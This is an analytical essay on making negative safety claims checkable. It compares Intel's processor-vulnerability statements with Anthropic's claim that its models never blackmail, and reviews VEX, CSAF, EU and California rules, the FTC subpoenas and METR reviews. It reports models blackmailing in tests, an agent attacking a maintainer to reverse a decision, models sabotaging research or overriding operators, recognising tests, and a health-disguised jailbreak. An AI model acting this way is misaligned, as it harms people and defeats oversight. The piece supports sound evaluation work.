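The rules let an author invent the identifier for a vulnerability, so Intel could have created one for "any leak of stale data from the store buffers, fill buffers or load ports" and given it the status "under investigation". That would have stretched a format designed for single flaws, but customers would have known that Intel was making no promise about the buffers as a whole.

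VEX also requires very little evidence. The optional "status notes" field can record how the author determined the status, but a statement is valid without it, so a vendor that ran no attacks can publish the same entry as one that ran a thousand. CISA openly describes the justifications as assertions that a customer may accept or reject, and says a status is not meant to end the discussion.

VEX's justifications fit AI models poorly. Nobody has identified a component of Claude that produces blackmail, so Anthropic can't say that the component is missing or never runs. Training that makes blackmail rarer doesn't "completely prevent" it either. A developer whose evidence is a test that found no problem would have to use the free-text explanation, and VEX has no rules about what that should include.

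### Catalogue numbers for AI failings

VEX statements usually refer to a CVE number, and most failures of AI models don't have one. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products, but its November 2025 policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and other unsafe model behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). The company takes those reports through other channels.

NVIDIA defends this division, arguing that a CVE for an individual model is usually the wrong scope because the real vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that load the model. This is persuasive when a flaw lets an attacker run code or steal files, since repairing the application removes the flaw. The argument is less persuasive for blackmail, because in the outside repetition of Anthropic's test, some models blackmailed in over 90 per cent of runs and others in none, although the simulated company was the same.

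Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that the CVE system was built around traditional threats and doesn't suit AI. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* says that if each researcher describes the same data-poisoning attack differently, companies find it harder to detect the attack or set deadlines for fixing it. Both companies sell security products, so they stand to gain if the problem looks serious, but Intel's customers did benefit from having a CVE number to look up.

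Progress has been slow. A working group on CVE and AI formed in August 2024, but at a 2025 conference two RAND researchers were still asking whether existing frameworks could adapt at all (Kian and Ferguson (2025), in *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*). The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI that July, but it addressed a different problem, the growing number of software flaws that people find with AI.

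The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is the closest thing to a catalogue of model failings. Many of its entries repeat ordinary software CVEs, but some record measurements of models. AVID-2026-R0059, from February 2026, describes a jailbreak that is disguised as an urgent health inquiry and works on several models. A developer could cite an entry like this by number in a claim about a successor model, but no developer appears to have published a VEX statement about how a model behaves.

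### The parts of a checkable claim

A negative claim about a model or a processor should therefore include more than VEX requires. Each part listed in the table would have exposed a failure in the Intel or Anthropic record if it had been included.

| Part of the claim | Failure it would have exposed |
|---|---|
| The hazard family, defined by its effect as well as by a list | Intel's list of four left out TAA, which reached the same buffers |
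| The exact version and settings | Wang couldn't tell which Cascade Lake steppings had the fix |
| Why the hazard is absent, and how to confirm that the protection is on | Ice Lake shipped with a protection switched off |
| The tests, the number of runs and the search effort | Intel had not run the attacks that VUSec sent in September 2018 |
| Whether training used material close to the test | Haiku 4.5 had practised on similar scenarios |
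| A result that would refute the claim | Intel and its critics could disagree about whether TAA counted |
| Whether unresolved contrary reports exist | Intel knew of TAA when it announced the hardware fix |
| A date for review | "Every Claude model" still seems to cover models released after the claim |
| A public correction if the claim fails | Intel recorded Ice Lake's wrong MDS_NO bit without mentioning that data could leak |

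Defining a family by its effect is harder for models than for processors. For MDS, the effect could be defined as a program obtaining data that another program, the operating system or another virtual machine left in the three buffers. For blackmail, a developer has to decide what makes it harmful. Lynch and colleagues mention a real incident in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected a code change from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal. This isn't blackmail in the usual sense, since the agent didn't threaten to reveal a secret. But a family defined as "harming or threatening people to change their decisions" would include it, and that definition is probably closer to what a worried customer has in mind.

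Developers can't test everything such a definition covers, but they can still report one status for the listed behaviours and another for the rest of the family, even if the second is only "unknown".

The OASIS standard CSAF has a useful rule for versions and settings. When a product consists of hardware and software, the author must list the two separately and then combine them, as in "Firmware 4.1 installed on Controller A 1.0". Each combination can have its own status. Under this rule, Intel would have had to say which combinations of Ice Lake processor and microcode it meant, because the leak depended on the microcode version.

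A negative claim about a language model should state the name the model was given in the test, along with the system prompt, the tools and any safeguards around the model. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had a different, randomly chosen name. Many businesses rename the model, so a score for "Claude" may make their products look safer than they are.

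Lynch and colleagues give a good account of their testing. They report the number of runs per model, the model that classified the outcomes, the confidence intervals and the models they refined each scenario against. They also published the transcripts, including 240 for the sabotage scenario. A developer reporting that a search found no failing should also say how long it searched and whether the same method finds the failing in a model known to have it.

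A negative claim should also state how failures are counted. The automated auditor described in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so one run may contain several branches. If the model misbehaves in one of five branches, the run can be counted as a failure, a fifth of a failure or, if only the last branch counts, possibly no failure.

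VEX requires the dates of issue and revision but has no field for when a claim is due for review. The natural time to review a claim about a model is when its successor is released, or on a fixed date if no successor has been released by then. CSAF has a good rule for corrections, which requires an author who withdraws an advisory to keep the revision history and add a note describing the original content and the reason for withdrawing it. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale. The system card for Opus 4.6 opens with a dated list of changes, including a correction of one benchmark score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent. The change from "almost perfect" to "perfect" for Haiku 4.5 deserved such an entry more than that correction did.

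### Saying that a contrary report exists

A vendor under embargo can't describe the attack, but it can disclose that it has an unresolved report. Security teams already keep the necessary records. OpenAI often reserves a CVE number once it has confirmed an issue and begun work on a fix, and the number stays private until disclosure. The "open" status in CSAF means only that a company has acknowledged a report.

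The disclosure could be a standard sentence: "We have [or do not have] an unresolved report that, if correct, would contradict this statement." It has to appear in every claim, because if vendors included it only when they had such a report, its presence would alert attackers, and vendors would be tempted to leave it out.

In May 2019, Intel would have had to choose the first version, because the Graz team had told it four days before the announcement that TAA worked on Cascade Lake. Researchers could also have used the sentence to check on the vendor. If the Graz team had never written to Intel, Intel would have declared in good faith that it had no such report, because it had overlooked VUSec's submission. VUSec would have known at once that something was wrong, seven weeks before Intel actually told the group about the oversight.

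Attackers can infer from a "yes" that the buffers are worth studying. The added risk in this case looks small, because Intel was publishing four attacks on the same buffers that day and many people were about to study them anyway. The risk would be larger for an obscure component that nobody had thought to examine. A vendor in that position can avoid giving this hint by waiting to make the claim until it has resolved the report.

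The sentence would also lose its value if large vendors always answered "yes". It helps to include only reports that would contradict the particular statement and to give the age of the oldest one. A report open for a week is normal, but one open for eight months is a reason to ask questions.

### Intel's claim, rewritten

This version uses only what Intel knew or could have found out by 14 May 2019. The details marked as illustrative are invented.

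> Production 2nd Generation Xeon Scalable processors (Cascade Lake, steppings 6 and 7) running microcode version A or later (illustrative) are not affected by CVE-2018-12126, CVE-2018-12127, CVE-2018-12130 or CVE-2019-11091. Preproduction stepping 5 does not have the full protection. On steppings 6 and 7, a failed load no longer passes stale data to other instructions. The hardware does not empty the store buffers, fill buffers or load ports. We are still investigating whether a program could read them in another way, and this statement does not cover that. We ran 25 attack programs on both steppings under default operating system settings and saw no leak through the four vulnerabilities (illustrative), but we have not yet run every program that researchers have sent us. We also have an unresolved report that a program can read data from these buffers on these processors. Until we resolve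 it, customers should avoid running untrusted code on the same machine as sensitive work. A demonstration of any of the four vulnerabilities on stepping 6 or 7 would refute this statement. We will review the statement by 14 August 2019 (illustrative). If it proves wrong, we will correct it on this page, explain the error and notify everyone who received the original announcement.

The sentence about emptying the buffers follows from Intel's description of the fix, but only Intel could confirm it. The statement doesn't mention TSX or transactions, so it reveals little about how TAA works. A cloud company could still have bought the processors and avoided the slowdown from the older MDS protections. It would also have known in May, instead of November, that it might need another protection later.

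Intel's marketing department would not have liked the fourth paragraph, because it qualifies a selling point and adds a warning that a competitor could quote. That is a real disadvantage for the company, but it comes from the unresolved report, not the format.

### Anthropic's claim, rewritten

The original sentence covered every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. The new version is dated 8 May 2026, like the technical post.

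> In our blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview made no blackmail attempt in 500 runs each (illustrative). For each model, this is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent in situations like those we tested. Blackmail here means threatening to reveal private information to change someone's decision. We do not claim that these models never take other harmful actions on their own initiative. In the test, the model was named Claude and could send email, and no outside safeguard checked its actions (illustrative). We think earlier models learned this behaviour from text about AI in pretraining. We have since trained models on ethical reasoning and on documents about Claude's constitution, which makes blackmail less likely but does not block it. We did not use scenarios like the test in the safety training of these five models, but they may have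 read descriptions of the test in pretraining. In 30 per cent of runs, they mentioned that they might be in a test (illustrative). Haiku 4.5 also scored zero, but we do not offer its score as evidence of safety because it was trained on similar scenarios and often recognised the test. In October 2025 we reported a handful of bad cases in a suite that included blackmail. None of them was blackmail (illustrative). Seven or more attempts in another 500 runs of any one model, under the same settings, would refute the limit of 0.6 per cent. We will also correct this statement if we confirm a single case in real use. We have no unresolved report that would contradict it (illustrative). This statement does not cover later models. We will review it when we release the next one, and by 8 November 2026 at the latest (illustrative).

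The threshold is seven because a model with a true rate of 0.6 per cent would average three attempts in 500 runs and would make seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time. Without a threshold, a critic and the developer could disagree about whether a single attempt refuted the claim or was bad luck.

The review would have come twenty days after the post, on 28 May, when Anthropic published the system card for Opus 4.8. Anthropic would then have had to test that model or say that it hadn't. A later review would have had to address the summer case studies, in which Claude models overrode their operators.

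The rewritten claim is also much longer than the original, and journalists will quote at most one sentence of it, so the first sentence should be safe to quote alone. "Five Claude models made no blackmail attempt in 500 runs each" is about as short as "the models never engage in blackmail", and a reader can't easily mistake it for a promise.

### Objections

Publishing a test makes it easier to train on. A developer may do this deliberately, as Anthropic did when it trained two models on scenarios close to its own test, or descriptions of the test may end up in later models' training data. In both cases the score improves but becomes less informative. This happens sooner when a claim describes its test more precisely.

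One remedy is to publish the definition of the family, the counts and a few examples, and have a third party keep other variants secret. Anthropic seems to see the value of keeping tests separate from training data, since it gives the test's distance from its other training data as one reason for studying agentic misalignment. But if a developer holds the secret variants itself, customers have to trust that it never used them.

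A third party could write its variants after the developer has finished training the model. Before running them, it would publish a digital fingerprint of the set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a scenario. It would check that the variants still produce blackmail in a model known to blackmail, because a variant that never produces it gives every model a clean score. Then it would run the new model and publish only the counts. Suppose a model blackmailed in none of 300 public runs and in 12 of 300 secret ones (invented figures). The gap would be strong evidence that the public score no longer reflected the model's general behaviour.

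Secret tests also become less reliable with use. If the third party runs them through the developer's own service, the scenarios pass through the developer's computers, so the two need an agreement that the developer won't keep them. Even if the developer sees only the scores, it can submit many versions of its model and gradually tune it to a test it has never seen. The third party therefore has to limit the number of attempts and replace the scenarios regularly.

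Keeping test scenarios secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. Haiku 4.5 did so with blackmail scenarios that it can't have read about. Held-out variants protect against memorised answers, but a claim still needs separate evidence about whether the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it.

Publishing details could also help attackers. Most parts of a checkable claim don't reveal how an attack works, and the third party can hold the prompts or programs that do. The settings can help attackers, though. When Anthropic published the rates of harmful answers with and without a system prompt, it told people looking for harmful answers which configuration to try. But they could have found this out in an afternoon, while a business that uses the model without a system prompt might never have run the comparison.

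The hardest objection to answer is that a carefully bounded claim may give users very little information. A hospital considering giving an AI agent access to its email wants to know whether the agent is safe. The rewritten claim, which covers only 500 runs in a fictional company, doesn't answer that question.

The vendor should also say what customers can do differently because of the claim. In VEX, "not affected" already means that customers need no remedy. Intel could have said that owners of protected Cascade Lake chips didn't need the software protection against the four listed leaks, but shouldn't rely on the hardware to protect the buffers in general. Anthropic could say that its blackmail result is a reason to prefer a newer model to Opus 4, but not a reason to stop supervising what the model sends.

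Sometimes an honest claim will be that customers should change nothing. Vendors have little reason to volunteer this, and CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) describes issuing even an ordinary VEX statement as a business decision for most suppliers. But if a test doesn't justify dropping a safeguard, customers need to know that before they drop it.

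## Who can check a claim and what follows if it is wrong

An operating system that reads MDS_NO drops a protection because the vendor says the new processor doesn't need it. A comparable European Union rule lets an AI developer skip some external testing if the developer judges a new model no riskier than an earlier one.

### The European rule for successors

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

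The developer makes the comparison separately for each kind of large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. It has to know the reference model well, and that model must normally have passed the chapter's full risk assessment. The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
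- The developer knows of no change in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably increase the risk.

A model that qualifies gets much less scrutiny. Its developer doesn't have to bring in qualified independent evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists only one other exception to that requirement, which applies when the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model after release or, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, publish a summary of its safety findings. It still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but the public may never see the justification.

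The benchmark condition should exclude most flagship models from the exemption, since developers usually release them because they are more capable. The exemption suits cheaper versions and small updates. But risk also depends on a model's tendencies. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more harmful answers than Fable 5. A developer that had never run that comparison could truthfully have said it knew of no worse tendency, so the last condition favors developers that test less.

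If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or to put the newer model through everything it skipped. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, so a developer working at that pace could replace a model before the deadline.

Under the AI Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaching the Act, and a careful comparison that later proves wrong is not automatically a breach.

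### False statements in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

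The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the model would contribute to it in one of a few listed ways. Extortion by a model acting without meaningful human involvement is on the list, so blackmail could in principle qualify. But a claim about blackmail in a simulated company has little bearing on mass casualties, and a court would probably find that the law doesn't cover the statement "the models never engage in blackmail", even if it were false.

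The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The California Legislature added this exception when it amended the bill, and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable.

Intel's May 2019 announcement is a useful test of how much the exception would excuse. If the people who wrote it had never heard of the TAA report, they acted in good faith. But a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable for the company to announce a fix without asking its own security team, so a developer can't automatically avoid liability by keeping its press office uninformed.

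SB 53 also partly covers omissions. A developer may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers must also say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

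Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the rule excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion is sensible for an incident register, but it means developers usually don't have to send the state the sort of evidence that would contradict a claim about agentic misalignment.

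### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is examining safety claims on behalf of buyers. Its investigation of AI companies became public at the end of September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

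Axios first reported the FTC's demands in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives more of the details, which come from one person familiar with the matter. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents and safeguards. It also asks for marketing materials, so the agency could compare what a company told customers with what its staff wrote to each other at the time.

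The FTC has not said which statements, if any, it thinks are misleading. It can call a claim deceptive if the claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects a purchase. Its standard is stricter for vendors than California's in one respect, because the FTC doesn't need to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has also long expected advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it.

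That standard fits the broad reading of "not affected" quite well, because it depends on what a buyer would take the words to mean. But it could also discourage companies from being precise. Precise claims are easier to prove false than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to publish fewer numbers and more general descriptions.

### METR inside Anthropic

Regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, but METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had assessed Mythos 5.2 before its launch, checked one of Anthropic's negative claims while the company was still making it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though the pace had still less than doubled (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

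METR had also read the private version of that report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

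Anthropic's sentence is true if read narrowly, because 1.97 is less than 2. But it would still have given readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to that figure, and no outsider could have known this from the public text. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

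METR estimates that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate, and that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Because these figures are so uncertain and are for a later date than Anthropic's, they don't by themselves show that the August sentence was wrong. The private report is better evidence on that point.

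#### What METR saw and what readers can see

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees. According to a passage from METR's report, reprinted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they also saw training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

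Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, so METR reached no conclusion on that.

Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

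METR's agreement allowed it to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of VUSec's RIDL paper had no such information in May 2019. Readers of METR's report can't check its conclusion, but they at least know that the published evidence is incomplete.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and, by its own account, strong social ties between some of its people and employees of AI companies. The two groups also share office space. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR is fairly open about this, and disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that METR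 might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The complaint about authority is right, and METR could not fix the problem by being more candid. The complaint about independence implies that METR would be reluctant to contradict Anthropic, but so far it hasn't really been. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and judged its evidence inadequate to show that the risk from automated research was "very low", although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a small error of the same kind as treating an attack nobody tried as an attack that failed.

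Review terms vary, and readers need to look for them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require some redactions. An arrangement like this would have caught Intel's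 May 2019 problem only if the evaluator could also have disclosed publicly that an unresolved report existed.

### Testing before release

Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested pre-release versions of Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5.2, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute can draw on government expertise in weapons and hacking that a company may lack. But it gets access to models by agreement with the developers, and it has no power to stop a release.

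Reviewers also have limited time. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible. Most of its evidence still came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Such a review can catch a claim that doesn't follow from the company's own data, but it is much less likely to find a failure the company has never seen.

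### Bounties and legal protection

A bounty pays people who would otherwise have to search for flaws at their own expense. AI developers have also offered bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with weapons, and OpenAI offered the same amount for one that got GPT-5 to answer a set of biology questions. OpenAI chose the participants and made them sign a confidentiality agreement.

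These schemes reward evidence against a claim about safeguards. A researcher who caught Opus 4.7 attempting blackmail might have earned nothing, even though the result would have refuted a claim much more likely to be quoted. Developers could easily change this by offering a bounty for any result that meets the published condition for refuting that claim.

Researchers also need to know that a company won't sue them or close their accounts. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. That policy doesn't bind companies, and it isn't clear that testing whether a model will blackmail a fictional executive counts as security research.

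The European code (Samwald and colleagues) goes further. Its signatories promise not to retaliate, in court or by technical means, against independent evaluators for testing a model and publishing what they find. The evaluators must act responsibly, for instance by leaving users' confidential data alone and following the developer's disclosure policy. That policy can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, compared with the fourteen months VUSec waited.

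Six weeks would have been too short for Intel, but it is more reasonable for most AI developers, since they can fix problems faster.

### What the errors cost chipmakers

For Cascade Lake and Ice Lake, the visible consequences were mostly technical. Intel issued advisories and microcode, paid bounties, and listed the incorrect Ice Lake bit as an erratum. Customers had to install the updates and accept any loss of speed.

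After Intel disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, American buyers sued to recover such costs, and their claims were combined into one federal case in Oregon, *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation*. They said they had overpaid for processors that were less secure, or slower once patched, than Intel had led them to expect. The court dismissed the case in 2022, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

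A suit against Intel's competitor AMD was more relevant to negative claims. On 3 January 2018 AMD said that differences in its design meant a "near zero risk" from the second version of Spectre. Eight days later it said the attack applied to its processors and announced updates. Its share price fell, and investors sued. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2019. AMD's first statement had not ruled out a vulnerability, since a processor can be vulnerable in principle but very hard to attack.

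Downfall led to another suit in November 2023, when five buyers accused Intel of knowing since 2018 that the instructions involved could leak data. Like VUSec's complaint about its overlooked submission, the accusation concerned how Intel handled warnings it already had. Plaintiffs need early reports most, but usually only the vendor has a full list of them.

The Meltdown, Spectre and AMD cases suggest that chipmakers have faced little legal risk from their statements about security. AI developers can't count on the same treatment, because the plaintiffs in those cases complained mainly of lower value and slower machines, while an AI agent that deletes a customer's files or attacks another company's network causes a specific loss.

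### Who gains from finding the counterexample

A vendor can usually find the result that contradicts its claim more easily than anyone else can. Intel had a working Ice Lake fix months before Moghimi's report, but nothing in the system would have rewarded the company for announcing the leak in November 2019. The table shows how each arrangement would probably affect a vendor in that position.

| Arrangement | If the vendor finds and publishes a counterexample | If the vendor doesn't look |
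|---|---|---|
| EU "similarly safe or safer" rule | It may lose the exemption and have to do the full assessment | It keeps the exemption until someone else finds the problem |
| SB 53 | The good-faith exception can still protect the original statement | It may have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable |
| FTC inquiry | Its records show prompt correction, but also an error | It may lack a reasonable basis for the claim |
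| Bounty | It pays nothing and gains nothing directly | It pays an outsider who finds the problem |
| Evaluator with internal access | It can explain the problem first | The evaluator may find it and report it |

SB 53 comes closest to rewarding correction, because a company that promptly corrects a mistake has a good argument that it made the original claim honestly. It would lose that protection if it repeated the claim after finding a counterexample. The European rule creates the worst incentive of the group, at least in the short run, because the developer that looks hardest for counterexamples is the most likely to lose its exemption.

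Anthropic has published counterexamples anyway. Its August report disclosed that its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the gap retroactively worsened the company's rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". Anthropic also reported the fourth hacking-test incident, which it found only because preparing material for METR had prompted a second search. That is some evidence that an evaluator's presence makes a company search its own files more thoroughly.

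Under a long-standing American aviation scheme, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, provided it was not a crime or an accident. The reports go into a database that other pilots can learn from. A regulator could offer AI developers similar terms, with a lower fine or more time to finish the skipped assessment for a company that reports a counterexample to its own claim before anyone else does. The offer would have to exclude companies that had already received an outsider's report, because otherwise Intel could have claimed it for TAA.
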